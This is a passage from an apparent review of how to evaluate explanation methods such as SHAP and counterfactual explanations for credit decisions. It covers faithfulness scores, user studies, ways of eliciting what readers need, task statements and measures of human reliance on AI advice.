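The deletion test gave opposite answers when the replacement values changed. Scores can also disagree when the replacement values stay the same. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a small example with four features, called A to D here, and a model whose score for one input is 20. Three explanations of that score each give the four features different attributions, and so have a different top two. The researchers apply three published criteria:

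- **Infidelity** compares each attribution with the drop in the score when that feature alone is replaced, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the drop when the top two features are deleted together. Higher is better.
- **Sufficiency** is the drop when only the top two features are kept. Lower is better.

| Top two features | Infidelity | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
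|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | **0** | 14 | 19 |
| B and C | 25.5 | 15 | **13** |
| C and D | 28 | **19** | 14 |

Each explanation does better on one test. Replacing A alone lowers the score by 12 points, far more than replacing any other single feature does, so an explanation that predicts such changes has to rank A first. But A and B on their own produce a score of only 1, so they are a poor choice for someone who wants features that are enough to produce the result.

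Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the disagreement isn't measurement error. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of important features doesn't specify one. The list could mean that the prediction depends on these features or that they are enough to produce it. Anyone who computes a faithfulness score has to decide what the explanation claims, which altered inputs to try and how to combine the results. The researchers think the right choices depend on what the explanation is for.

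They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the "principal reasons". Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the joint effect, giving 2 points to each of the two features, so a letter with room for two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. If the file wrongly showed heavy credit use, correcting it would remove 4 points, more than correcting either listed item, but the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

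Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem, but it could leave real reasons out of the letter. If a model adds a single penalty when either of two things is wrong, and both are wrong, fixing just one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear. Shanklin and colleagues don't say which ranking lenders should use. Their analysis covers feature attributions and lists of selected features, and they suggest only that something similar may hold for counterfactual explanations. The invented lender should choose the faithfulness test before seeing the results and be able to say why it suits a rejection letter. A maker who can choose among several tests afterwards will probably find one on which the new explainer does best.

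### When a faithful explanation is uninformative

An explanation can also be perfectly faithful to the model and still be useless. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an "explanation" that only repeats the prediction. It depends on the model, concerns the right person and contains nothing false, but the reader already knew the prediction.

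They therefore consider how far an explanation narrows down what the model could be. Suppose an applicant knows that the lender uses some kind of decision tree and that it predicted 0.8 for them. Very many trees fit that description. An explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call it informative if the trees that remain are less flexible as a group, and they measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. In symbols, an explanation is informative if

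R(functions with the same prediction and explanation) < R(functions with the same prediction).

By this definition, SHAP is not informative about a model that could be a decision tree of any depth. The SHAP values for an applicant depend on the overall average prediction and on predictions for people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can keep all of those fixed while making almost arbitrary predictions for everyone else. If the reader knows that the tree has at most a certain depth, those other predictions are more constrained, and SHAP becomes informative.

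The same holds for the counterfactual explanations that existing software produces, which only identify some nearby change that would have altered the decision. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the smallest such change would be informative even for very complex models, because it implies that no smaller change would have altered the decision. According to Günther and colleagues, practical implementations never guarantee this.

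They conclude that current local explanations are meaningless for auditing and regulation unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that its explanations are stable around the case. This is a serious objection for an auditor who wants to know how the model treats women in general, but less serious for an applicant, who doesn't need to reconstruct the model. If the letter correctly names a level of debt at which the applicant would have been a low risk, it is useful to an applicant who can reach exactly that level, even if nothing follows about other levels.

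It is also hard to say where real models fall. The tree-based models in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study each combined 50 to 285 trees, each at most six levels deep. Neither theorem about single trees directly covers such a combination, and Günther and colleagues can so far tell only whether an explanation carries any information, not how much.

### Whether higher scores mean better understanding

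Studies with images were the first to suggest that technical scores might not predict what people get from explanations. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had people classify images using attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model. Automatic scores for the maps correlated poorly with how well people and the AI performed together. On the hard task of telling dog breeds apart, human-AI teams using the maps did worse than the AI alone.

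*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 1,150 participants in which the usefulness of attribution methods varied widely across three scenarios. According to Baer and colleagues, the study found no clear link between faithfulness scores and people's ability to predict the model, and for some datasets people predicted the model less well when explanations were more faithful.

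These results are difficult to interpret because people can often recognise what is in a picture without any explanation, and because the methods differed in appearance and complexity as well as in faithfulness. Baer and colleagues therefore designed an experiment that varied only correctness.

Their 200 participants, recruited online, saw a series of curves and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. Every curve contained a planted peak (for A) or valley (for B) among random ups and downs of about the same size. A coloured band marked where to look, but not whether to expect a peak or a valley. For one group, the band sat over the planted feature. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways until it overlapped the feature by 85%, 70% or 55%. An explanation that was "70% correct" was therefore slightly misplaced on every curve, rather than right for 70% of them.

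Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. This task is called forward simulation, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correctness of explanations | Participants | Mean accuracy | Described the right pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
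| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% correctness than with fully correct explanations (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2), and 16.5 points lower at 55% (9.0 to 24.0). At 85%, it was 6.6 points lower, but the interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers had decided beforehand that a loss of 10 points, or two extra mistakes in 20, would matter, and the data neither show nor rule out a loss that large at 85%.

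Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, because accuracy hardly fell any further between 70% and 55%. But a steady decline would also fit these results. Accuracy fell by similar amounts, 6.6 and 8.1 points, in the two steps from 100% to 70%. At 70%, participants were already within five points of guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall further.

Of the 51 participants who saw fully correct explanations, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern that the AI supposedly used. Participants' own impressions were also a poor guide to their understanding. Among those with fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 37% of those with the worst explanations, who did barely better than guessing. A lender that relied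 on a satisfaction survey would miss most of the damage done by bad explanations.

Because every group received some explanation, the experiment can't show whether a misplaced band misleads people or merely fails to help them. Baer and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people did worse at classifying birds or architectural styles when given deliberately wrong explanations than when given correct ones. These results are good evidence that very unfaithful explanations harm understanding, but there is no comparable evidence that a slightly more faithful explanation improves it. Nobody can yet convert a deletion score into a place on the scale from 55% to 100%, so a lender can't tell whether its SHAP charts are in the harmful range.

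### Eight versions of SHAP in front of reviewers

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested real SHAP values on tasks much closer to the lender's. Their 37 participants, only five of whom were professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases covering card fraud, consumer credit, income and maternal health. Each screen showed the model's risk score and the case details. Most also showed a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values with short written reasons, and some had no explanation, for comparison. Participants decided whether each case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked any explanation as clear or confusing.

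The table gives the results for the eight versions of SHAP as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 1.58 means the odds were 58% higher. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with no explanation, and those for clarity compare it with the average explanation.

| What replaces an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
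| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from real cases, drawn together | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values from real cases, drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from cases similar to this one | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from a counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with chosen predictions | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

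No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. The highest odds ratio, 1.19, has a standard error of 0.23, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. For a reviewer who is right 70% of the time without help, that interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 65% to 80% with the explanation. The study therefore doesn't rule out a gain of ten points, which would be valuable to a lender.

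The effect on confidence is clearer. All eight estimates are above 1, and three versions raised confidence substantially. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, or relying on a machine too much. That is a reasonable worry, but higher confidence alone doesn't demonstrate it. They would have to show that reviewers with explanations accepted more of the model's mistakes, and the reported results don't separate those cases.

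Participants saw approximate SHAP values, which a neural network had learned to produce quickly. The network was accurate for most versions, but not for the two that raised reviewers' confidence most. Its most important feature matched that of a careful calculation only 53% of the time for the version based on counterfactuals, and 63% for the version based on similar cases. The results for these two versions may partly reflect the approximation.

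The researchers tested whether technical scores predict people's responses, controlling for the difficulty of the case and the reviewer's experience. No standard score was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. In the averages for the eight versions, replacing absent features with zero gave the best deletion score and the worst clarity. Reviewers also found two other versions less clear than average: the most stable one, which used random values from a fixed range, and the one based on chosen predictions, which was the sparsest and had the best insertion score. With only eight versions and wide margins of error, this pattern could be coincidence, but there is no sign that a better technical score makes a chart easier to read.

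This test related the scores to clarity and confidence, not to accuracy, so it can't show whether a more faithful chart leads to better decisions. The data might not have answered that question anyway, because the explanations had no measurable effect on accuracy for a score to predict.

### Scores for counterfactual explanations

The lender's other candidate needs different scores, because a sentence about debt doesn't rank features to delete. The most basic score is validity, which measures whether the model gives the other prediction after the suggested change. Researchers also measure sparsity, the number of features the counterfactual changes, and proximity, the total size of those changes.

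Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven technical scores with the opinions of 167 people. They generated counterfactuals for models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, and selected 85. Each participant rated twelve of these for qualities such as plausibility, sufficient detail and satisfaction.

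Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one score was significantly related to overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.31. It measures whether the changed case lies closer to real cases of the new class than to those of any other class. The other six scores had correlations below 0.1. Within single datasets, some relationships were stronger but differed in direction. Participants seemed to prefer fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity, while for heart disease no score was related to ratings. Combining several scores didn't reliably predict ratings either.

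The study could reliably detect only large correlations, because it had at most 30 counterfactuals per dataset. It also measured opinions rather than whether anyone could use the explanation. Still, it casts doubt on Sokol and Vogt's suggestion that new counterfactual explainers need only technical tests, since researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people. If people want short counterfactuals in one setting and detailed ones in another, a technical test can't determine which kind the lender's applicants need.

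One of the seven scores, completeness, would also be unfair in a comparison with SHAP because it rewards counterfactuals for agreeing with SHAP. It measures the share of the importance of SHAP's top features that belongs to the features the counterfactual changes. For the invented applicant, "less debt" would get 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%, even though the sentence is true and lower debt reduces the predicted risk more than higher income does.

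Validity is far more useful to the lender. Liedeker and colleagues' software found valid counterfactuals for only 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in the obesity data and 25 of 60 in the heart disease data. A lender has to write to every rejected applicant, so it couldn't use an explainer that failed this often, even if people liked the valid explanations. The lender can check validity over a weekend, and should do so before asking for any officer's or applicant's time. But if both explainers pass such checks and one scores a few hundredths higher on another measure, the lender still doesn't know which would help an officer notice a mistyped salary.

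## Finding out who needs an explanation and what for

Before comparing SHAP with the counterfactual explainer, the lender has to find out who will read the explanations, what those people already know and what they are trying to do. It can then write down an interpretive task at which a reader can succeed or fail. A project like this may start from the remark that users want explanations, but the lender can't test an explainer against that remark because it doesn't specify a decision or anything a reader could get wrong.

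### What people know and what they need

Researchers often sort the readers of explanations by role, such as "model consumer", or by expertise, from novice to expert. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue that these labels don't reliably show what a reader needs. Doctors and patients both consume a diagnostic model's output but probably need different explanations, while activists with no training in machine learning may want to find a model's errors as much as its developers do. The paper therefore describes what people know separately from what they need.

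Knowledge can be formal (theory from textbooks and courses), instrumental (skill with tools, gained through practice) or personal (memories, values and experience). Each type can concern machine learning, the field the data come from, or the milieu (physical and social surroundings). The hypothetical loan officers have instrumental knowledge of credit files and probably no knowledge of machine learning. A rejected applicant may lack both but may know something that nobody at the lender does, such as that they have repaid a loan the file still lists as open. A scale from novice to expert would put the applicant at the bottom despite that knowledge.

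Suresh and colleagues sort needs into three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, which they don't expect any method to achieve directly. The middle level has seven nearer-term objectives: improving a model, complying with regulations, deciding how to act on an output, justifying an action, finding out how a system uses one's data, learning about a field, and contesting a decision. The bottom level has five immediate tasks.

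| Task | Example from the invented lender |
|---|---|
| Assess how reliable a prediction is | An officer decides how far to trust a risk of 0.8 for someone with irregular earnings |
| Detect mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour | An officer notices that a prediction rests on a loan the applicant has repaid |
| Understand what information the model uses | An applicant finds out whether the model takes rent payments into account |
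| Understand how factors influence the output | A data scientist checks how much debt affects the predictions |
| Understand the model's strengths and limitations | A manager learns which customers the model often gets wrong |

The same task can serve several objectives. Detecting a mistake could help an officer decide what to do with a prediction or help an applicant contest one. Suresh and colleagues leave counterfactual explanations off the list because these are a means of carrying out a task. They recommend comparing similar explainers at this lowest level, since people can do the tasks directly and researchers can measure how well. The lender would still have to make "detect mistaken behaviour" more specific by saying which mistakes it wants officers to find.

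To test the framework, Suresh and colleagues applied it to 58 papers and found every category in more than one. This shows what researchers write about, which may differ from what people need. Debugging or improving a model came up in 21 of the papers, and contesting a decision in only seven. The framework leaves out persuasion because companies impose that need on their users, so it doesn't cover the purpose of, for example, a lender that mainly wants fewer complaints.

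### The questions an explanation could answer

A need can also be described as a question. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a bank of questions that people might ask about an AI system. They started with categories of questions that existing explainers can answer, then interviewed 20 designers and user researchers at IBM about what their products' users wanted to know. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the original categories. Most of the others were too specific to one product or were about matters that explainers rarely cover, such as how the system will change over time.

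The question bank has nine categories. Three cover the model's training data, its performance and the use of its output, and mostly call for documentation. The other six are questions for an explainer, and each has a different answer for the invented applicant with a low income and high debt.

| Question | Answer in the invented case |
|---|---|
| How does the model work in general? | Low debt always gives 0.2. With high debt, a low income gives 0.8 and a high income 0.3 |
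| Why this prediction? | Low income contributed 0.30 and high debt 0.20, compared with the average prediction |
| Why not a low risk? | Someone with the same income but low debt would have got 0.2 |
| What if the applicant earned more? | The predicted risk would be 0.3 |
| What would have to change to get a low risk? | Paying off the debt would bring it to 0.2 |
| What could change without affecting the prediction? | Neither feature, because only low income with high debt gives 0.8 |

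SHAP ranks income above debt, yet paying off the debt would lower the predicted risk more. The two explanations answer different questions, so neither is wrong. Income ranks first partly because only a fifth of the background cases have a low income, while half have high debt. If half had a low income, SHAP would give about 0.19 for income and 0.24 for debt, reversing the order. Paying off the debt would still cut the predicted risk to 0.2, because that prediction depends only on the model and this applicant.

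*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turned the question bank into a guide for choosing explainers. It lists SHAP under "why" questions and counterfactual explanations under questions about how to get a different prediction. The guide would therefore suggest SHAP for an officer who asks why a predicted risk is so high.

But the same researchers warn that people can ask one question for several reasons. An officer who asks "why" to justify a rejection may need only the two bars on the SHAP chart. An officer who asks "why" to look for errors may need the answer to a "what if" question, namely which record (here, the debt) would make the most difference if it were wrong.

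### Interviews, observation and prototypes

The 2021 procedure that Liao and colleagues built around these questions has four steps:

1. Designers ask users what they want to know about the system, and why.
2. They group the questions by type and decide which types matter most. Separately, they turn the reasons into a list of requirements.
3. Together with engineers, they match the most important types of question to explainers.
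4. They build a prototype, check it against the requirements and revise it.

The interviews should come after everyone understands the work that the AI will support. For each question a person raises, the interviewer asks why they want to know and what a good answer would look like. A designer in the 2020 study gave an example of why the reasons matter. Users of a supply-chain tool want to know why a delivery will be late so they can tell whether they can do anything about it. They can't change bad weather, but they might solve a smaller problem with a quick call.

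Klünder (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, compared ways of collecting such needs at a German IT consultancy whose staff used the same personnel-management software. The study included two focus groups of six people, 18 interviews and an online survey with 188 usable responses. The survey collected the most needs, but many were repeats. Interviews produced the most distinct needs per participant for the time they took, and few lasted longer than half an hour. People named more needs, and more varied ones, when they talked freely before seeing a list of possible types. The lender could likewise interview officers without prompts at first and show them the question bank towards the end.

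Klünder counted needs but did not test whether meeting them helped anyone, and people often misjudge what would help them. When asked whether they need an explanation, they tend to say yes because they see no harm in having one, which Klünder calls the "why-not mentality". But explanations can make software harder to use and more mentally demanding.

People are also unlikely to ask for something they have never seen. The 2020 interviews yielded only three user questions about what would happen if an input changed or how to get a different prediction. But few commercial products offered explanations of that kind, and the designers saw uses for them once the interviewers raised the idea. Liao and colleagues note that learning about a new type of explanation can change how much people want it. So the lender shouldn't conclude that applicants have no use for counterfactual explanations just because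 they don't ask for them.

People may not choose the explanation they understand best, even after seeing the options. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which lay users preferred visual explanations to written ones but had trouble interpreting them. In another study it cites, researchers interviewed people about an automated financial adviser and used the results to design explanations of its recommendations, but SHAP-based explanations still did not improve users' understanding.

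Schmude and colleagues' own study shows that people's suspicions about a system can affect what they ask about it. They interviewed 24 people with little technical knowledge about either an algorithm that predicts employment prospects or a health wristband for elderly people. Participants had to decide whether to adopt the system, and could question the interviewer about it in two 15-minute periods. Those who thought the system risky asked about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. A loan applicant who suspects the lender of looking for excuses may also want to know why it uses a model at all, which neither SHAP nor a counterfactual explanation can answer. However, the participants were judging a system in general, and someone who has just been refused a loan might ask different questions.

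Observation can reveal needs that nobody mentions. Officers who never notice a certain kind of error won't bring it up in an interview, but the lender could find it by watching them work and then checking the same files more thoroughly. The lender could also note when officers open an applicant's payslips and ask what prompted them. Observation can't show how officers would use an explanation that doesn't exist yet, so the lender also needs a prototype, which could be a sketch on paper. Prototypes also expose flaws that are easy to miss in a plan. For example, a technology company's team that followed the 2021 procedure to build a system for a hospital found that its first design suggested changes nobody could make.

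### Satisfaction and stated preferences

People who already work with explainers can draw on experience when judging them. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people from companies and universities who work on language technology. SHAP was the most common method, with eight users, followed by LIME with seven. Only four of the 15 considered their methods sufficient for their goals. Most wanted explanations to justify a model's outputs or win users' trust, and some wanted to debug the model. They valued faithfulness and simplicity most, but had trouble judging an explanation's quality. An explanation that made sense to them could also be unclear to a client.

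This seems to conflict with Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, in which 26 of 34 respondents said their explainer had helped them moderately or significantly. The results may differ mainly because the questions did, since a method can help without being enough. Both samples were also small and self-selected. Neither result shows whether SHAP helps with a particular task, but the interviews suggest that its popularity doesn't mean its users are satisfied.

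Two surveys from 2022 measured how people's preferences vary with an explanation's purpose. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 experts and 32 online workers with investment experience to rate the importance of twelve criteria from 1 to 5. The experts rated them for up to six purposes and the online workers for five. The table gives the combined averages for some criteria and purposes.

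| Criterion | Judging what a system can do | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Showing how certain the prediction is | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |

Faithfulness mattered most for auditing, and completeness mattered much more there than it did for decisions. Ease of understanding mattered less to auditors, who can take their time. Participants consistently wanted explanations to come with a statement of their limitations, which few explainers provide. Experts and online workers mostly agreed, but online workers cared more about explanations that suit the individual reader (an average rating of 3.88, compared with 3.14 from experts).

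Liao and colleagues suggest weighting an explainer's technical scores by these ratings to get a total for each purpose. But the twelve ratings for decision support range only from 3.09 to 4.31, so the total would usually be close to a plain average. Liao and colleagues also caution that the samples were small and that opinions may not match behaviour. The lender could use the ratings to decide what to check first, such as whether officers can tell how certain a prediction is, but not to choose between the two explainers. The ratings are even less useful for applicants, because contesting a decision was not one of the six purposes.

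### Whether users can pick their own explainer

Vlases and Morrison (2026) argue in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* that users can't be expected to choose well between explainers. This would be a problem if the lender put both explainers on the screen and let each officer pick, instead of choosing one itself. Only some explainers can resolve any particular uncertainty. People express their uncertainty in ordinary language, but conventional interfaces make them select a technique. To select the right one, they would have to know which questions each technique answers, and most have no reason to know this.

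In their notation, ω is the user's uncertainty, which includes the case, the prediction and the gap in the user's understanding. E*(ω) is the set of explainers that would resolve it. The selection problem occurs when the chosen explainer ê is not in that set:

ê ∉ E*(ω)

For example, an applicant who wanted to lower their predicted risk and picked the SHAP chart might spend a year looking for a better-paid job when paying off the debt would have lowered it more. The argument shows that such mistakes are possible, but Vlases and Morrison leave the question of how common they are to future research. The problem remains when a developer chooses the explanation, because developers may know the techniques but not what the user wants to find out.

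They propose that users type their questions and a language model routes each one to a suitable explainer. Officers wouldn't have to learn what SHAP is, but the router would receive only the question, not the reason for asking it. It might send "Why is this risk so high?" to SHAP both for an officer who has to justify a rejection and for one who is looking for errors. Vlases and Morrison suggest that the system could ask about the user's goal before choosing an explainer. They haven't tested this, and a lender that used a router would have to test it along with the explainers.

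### Writing down the task

The lender can now replace "users want explanations" with a short task statement for each group of readers. Each statement should specify who the readers are, which decision they face, what they have to work out, what counts as getting it right and what happens if they get it wrong. It should not mention SHAP or counterfactual explanations, because naming either could favour it before the comparison starts.

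Deciding which answers count as right needs the most care. Suppose the invented lender approves applications with a predicted risk below 0.25. The applicant then has to reduce their debt, and "earn more" is a wrong answer because it would lower the risk only to 0.3. If the limit were 0.35, either change would be enough, and the better answer would depend on which one the applicant could manage.

The applicant's statement must also allow for a mistake by the lender. Suresh and colleagues warn that an explanation such as "Had your income been $3000 higher, you would have received the loan" puts the onus on the applicant to change. If the task were only to find a change that leads to approval, a letter could pass the test even if it led the applicant to pay a debt they no longer owe.

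| | Loan officer (invented case) | Rejected applicant (invented case) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Someone who knows credit files well but has no training in machine learning | Someone who knows their own finances but not the model |
| Which decision | Whether to accept the predicted risk or send the file back for correction | Whether to contest the rejection, or to change something and apply again |
| What they must work out | Whether the prediction rests on a wrong record, and which one | Whether the prediction rests on a wrong record and, if not, which change within their reach would bring the risk below the limit |
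| What counts as right | Naming the wrong record if there is one, and accepting the file if there isn't | Naming the wrong record if there is one, and otherwise a change they could make that brings the risk below the limit when the lender reruns the model |
| What happens if it goes wrong | The lender decides on false information, or the officer wastes time on a correct file | The applicant leaves an error unchallenged, or makes a costly change and gets another rejection |

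## Choosing a measure of success

The task statements determine which answers are correct, but the lender still has to turn people's answers into a number to compare explainers. Researchers have used many measures, some of what people think of an explanation and others of what they can do with it. The choice of measure can determine which explainer scores better.

### Ratings of clarity, trust and satisfaction

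Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. After an officer has used a chart for a while, the lender asks how much they agree with statements such as "I trust this model". The answers are useful because officers may ignore a chart they strongly dislike.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports the usual result from a loan-approval experiment. Average trust rose from 2.98 on a five-point scale with no explanation to 4.22 with interactive explanations. But these averages don't show whether the extra trust was justified, or whether loan officers would still overrule the model when they should.

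A long questionnaire about an explanation's qualities may yield little more information than a short one. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), about 200 people rated counterfactuals on seven scales, including feasibility, completeness and fairness. They seemed to form one general impression rather than seven separate judgements.

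Ratings can also miss differences in what people do. Participants in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) gave feedback to a game-playing agent and then saw how its behaviour had changed. Some saw the change on the board they had commented on, some on a board chosen for its clear contrast, and some on a random board. Their average satisfaction was 4.98, 4.90 and 4.61 respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. Yet people who saw the clear contrasts ended up with the best agents. They were also less likely than people who saw their own board again to say that the explanations showed them what their feedback had done.

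Still, ratings carry some information about behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. This correlation accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, and it does not show whether the advice was worth following.

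### Predicting the model and finding planted faults

Forward simulation tests whether people have learned something about a model by asking them to predict its output. Baer and colleagues used it to show that badly misplaced explanations harm understanding, but they call it a minimal requirement rather than a sign that people will decide well. It works best when people have no other way to guess the output. An experienced loan officer knows that heavy debt often leads to rejection and could predict many outputs without looking at the explanation, so a study needs a comparison group that gets no explanation.

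Counterfactual simulation, where people judge how a change to the input would affect the output, suits rejected applicants better, but the usual scoring can be too generous. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) scores people on whether they predict the direction in which the output moves. By that standard, "earn more" would count as correct for the invented applicant, even though earning more wouldn't bring their risk below a limit of 0.25.

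For data scientists, a natural measure is whether they can find a fault deliberately put into the model. The experimenter then knows the right answer, which is rarely true of faults that arise by accident. *Explanations are a Means to an End* includes a test of this type, using one language model trained on toxic comments and another trained on non-toxic ones. The auditor saw a prompt and the output of one of the two models, with or without descriptions of features found by a sparse autoencoder, and had to say whether that model was the one trained on toxic comments. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, took the place of a human auditor, so the test is a useful template, but its results are not evidence about how people would perform.

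A lender could copy the design by training a version of its model that penalises certain postcodes. It would have to include sound models too, since a data scientist who reports a fault every time would otherwise get a perfect score. The result might also overstate how useful the explainer is, because people who know they are being tested on finding faults look harder than usual, and planted faults may be cruder than real ones. The lender would learn little about its officers from this measure, because they check files rather than models.

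### Whether ratings and proxy tasks predict real decisions

Forward simulation is a proxy task, which researchers use in place of the decision that the explanation is supposed to support. In the best-known test of whether that substitution works, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either photographs of four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

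In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In another, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendation and its explanations.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Making their own decision** | | |
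| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed when the task changed. When they made their own decisions, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, although they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the similar meals. A developer who relied on ratings from the real task would have picked the explanation that was worse for catching errors. Forward simulation showed no difference between the explanations, while the real task showed a large one. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

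They think mental effort explains the reversal. To predict an AI, people have to study its explanation, but when making a decision they can skip it and accept the recommendation. A follow-up study with 11 people supports this indirectly. The participants made their own decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. A lender that asks officers to think aloud should therefore not treat the session as a sample of normal work.

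One artificial task with a simulated AI can't show how often ratings and proxy tasks mislead, but later studies have found similar gaps between opinion and performance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. People in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) welcomed explanations of scheduling advice, but the explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or their confidence.

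Another apparent confirmation, from loan decisions, is weaker than it looks. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 179 people judge four loan applications before and after seeing an explanation. The model was wrong about two of them. People given counterfactuals got 0.31 more cases right on average afterwards, while neither LIME's feature attributions nor if-then rules brought a significant improvement. Yet people were least satisfied with the counterfactuals and most satisfied with the rules.

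The improvement came mainly from one group, which had been told that the model was only 63% accurate, and that group's figures are inconsistent. After the explanations, its members reportedly agreed with the model on an average of 3.48 of the four cases. The model was wrong about two of the four, so anyone who agreed with it on all four got two right, and anyone who agreed on three got at most three right. The group could have averaged at most 2.52 correct decisions, but Chae and colleagues report 2.84. The study also had no group that reconsidered its decisions without an explanation, so any real gain could have come partly from reconsidering. This result is not a sound basis for choosing a counterfactual explainer.

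### Accuracy and time

Decision accuracy measures what most employers care about, but it can rise merely because officers accept more of the model's advice, as with the charts of random numbers. The size of the rise depends on how often the model is right in the test cases. Suppose officers follow the advice ten percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. If the model is right in 90% of the test cases, the officers' accuracy rises by eight points (nine gained, one lost). If it is right in half of them, their accuracy doesn't change.

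*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the share of cases in which people responded correctly to AI advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overruled wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

Time matters to a lender that processes thousands of files, but an officer may finish faster because the explanation pointed to the important record or because they stopped checking the others. In the nurse-scheduling study, eye tracking showed that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about, which suggests how officers could come to check less. The lender should log which records officers open as well as how long they take, and should count a faster decision as an improvement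 only if it is at least as accurate.

### Appropriate reliance

Officers rely on the model appropriately if they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured this in some way. The table lists the main behavioural measures they found.

| Measure | What it counts | Studies using it |
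|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | Final decisions that are right | 16 |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice that people accept | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | Own mistakes that people correct after right advice | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | Own right answers that people keep despite wrong advice | 9 |
| Under-reliance | Right advice that people reject | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice | 8 |
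| Switch fraction | Decisions that people change after seeing the advice | 8 |

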